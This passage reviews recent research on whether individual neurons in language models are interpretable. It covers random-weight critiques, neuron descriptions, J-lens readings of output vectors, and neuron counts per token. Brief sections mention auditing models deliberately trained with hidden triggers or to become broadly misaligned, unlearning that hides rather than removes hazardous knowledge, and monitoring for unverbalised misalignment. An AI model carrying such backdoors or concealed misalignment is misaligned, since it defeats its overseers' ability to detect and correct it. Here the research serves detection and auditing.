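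In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This criticism applies to neurons as much as to sparse features. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. The error came from testing a large number of small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons carries the same risk. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

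### The return to neurons

By 2026, several groups had begun to argue that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. They used gradients to trace circuits, the networks of units behind a particular output, directly through the neurons. Their result removes one of the main practical reasons for training an SAE.

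Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader argument in October. He helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a car feature had seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, to be stored there for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination. He also reports that ordinary architectural improvements, with size and training data unchanged, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable.

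The essay treats each neuron in a language model as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. It gives a rough estimate, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The contribution score behind H-Neurons ignores the sign of the activation, which is a problem because it would add together two roles that may be unrelated.

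What counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on it. He explains many odd combinations as "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The progression makes sense in hindsight, but a person who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted the last step, and a determined reader can probably find a link between almost any two concepts.

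A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. They traced which earlier units drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its strong activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

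AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because "US states" would probably be enough to pick out passages for a Colorado neuron. In a harder test, the researchers simulated a neuron by switching it off and replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

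The paper's evidence for sparsity is that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But a small average increase can include large increases on rare but important tokens. If the normal loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise averages 0.058 per token. If the whole rise fell on one token in 50, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9, and the probability of the right token would fall about 18-fold. Factual answers often depend on one or two tokens, so a direct test of factual accuracy would be more relevant to hallucination.

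### Reading what neurons add to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) focuses less on which inputs activate a neuron than on what the neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced that July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

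A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix for each layer, which translates a vector in the middle of the network into the words it tends to promote. Unlike multiplying by W_U directly, this accounts for what later layers usually do to the vector. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values, which can make the average unreliable. They got better readings by grouping similar activations and giving little weight to groups that gave poor readings.

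A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated inputs but add the same concept to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still add one concept in one context and another elsewhere.

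The John neuron's activations are negative on these prompts, so it adds the opposite of its output vector. Anyone who read the vector without checking the sign of the activations would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers, such as the two recurring H-Neurons in Gemma. Shone and Dunlap also switched off neurons involved in recalling facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

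The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether such neurons have practical uses. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because some of the signal lies outside the few neurons with obvious descriptions, though the classifiers' access to labels could also contribute to the gap.

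Shone and Dunlap used a neuron's output vector as a steering direction, and it worked about as well as directions made by trained methods. This is useful for developers who have no training examples. Like other steering results, this one doesn't show that the neuron normally controls the behaviour.

The post also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning. Researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to have hidden triggers, or to become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. It also suggested that fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, which fits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that H-Neurons exist before instruction tuning. However, these models were built as test cases, and ordinary instruction tuning is much more varied.

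Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Their evidence, which came partly from neurons, suggests that most of these methods hide the knowledge without removing it. Any intervention on hallucination neurons may likewise change what the model writes without changing what it knows.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a prediction may involve too many of them for anyone to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stay within it. The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed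 still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from setting the budget as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The budget is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. A fixed absolute budget would show how much this matters, though this effect seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise.

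The reply also qualifies the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them.

In mixture-of-experts models, the way the router sorts text can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends mostly geographical text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in geography, even if they would respond to other subjects too. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. The sorting itself therefore produces much of the apparent selectivity in those models.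 inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These results are counts of neurons and don't test any descriptions, so they don't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate. In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's work but asks how it serves the original aim of anticipating harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text could fail on the unusual prompts that safety researchers care about.

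Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. He gives practical urgency as the main reason, so the change doesn't imply that either neurons or sparse features are the better units.

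### Readable neurons with shared jobs

The findings about facts suggest how individual neurons could be interpretable even though no single one is responsible for a behaviour. A model might recall Canberra using neurons for Australia, capital cities, parliaments and planned towns. Each of these descriptions could be accurate, and the model could still answer correctly without any one of the neurons. Truthfulness and compliance are much broader than one fact, so there is even less reason to expect a single neuron to be responsible for either.

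Tests of descriptions examine one neuron at a time, so they don't show whether other neurons fit the same description. If an agent describes a neuron as promoting "No" after a false premise, and the description predicts its activity perfectly, fifty other neurons could still share that description. H-Neurons with strongly correlated partners may share a description with them, but a correlation shows only that two neurons are active together. They could still push the output in different directions.

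Reading the output vectors would help to tell these cases apart. Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons. A similar atlas for one of the six models that Gao and colleagues studied would let researchers list every neuron that is active on the same kinds of false answer as an H-Neuron and promotes the same words. They could then compare the effect of switching off all the listed neurons with that of switching off the H-Neuron alone.
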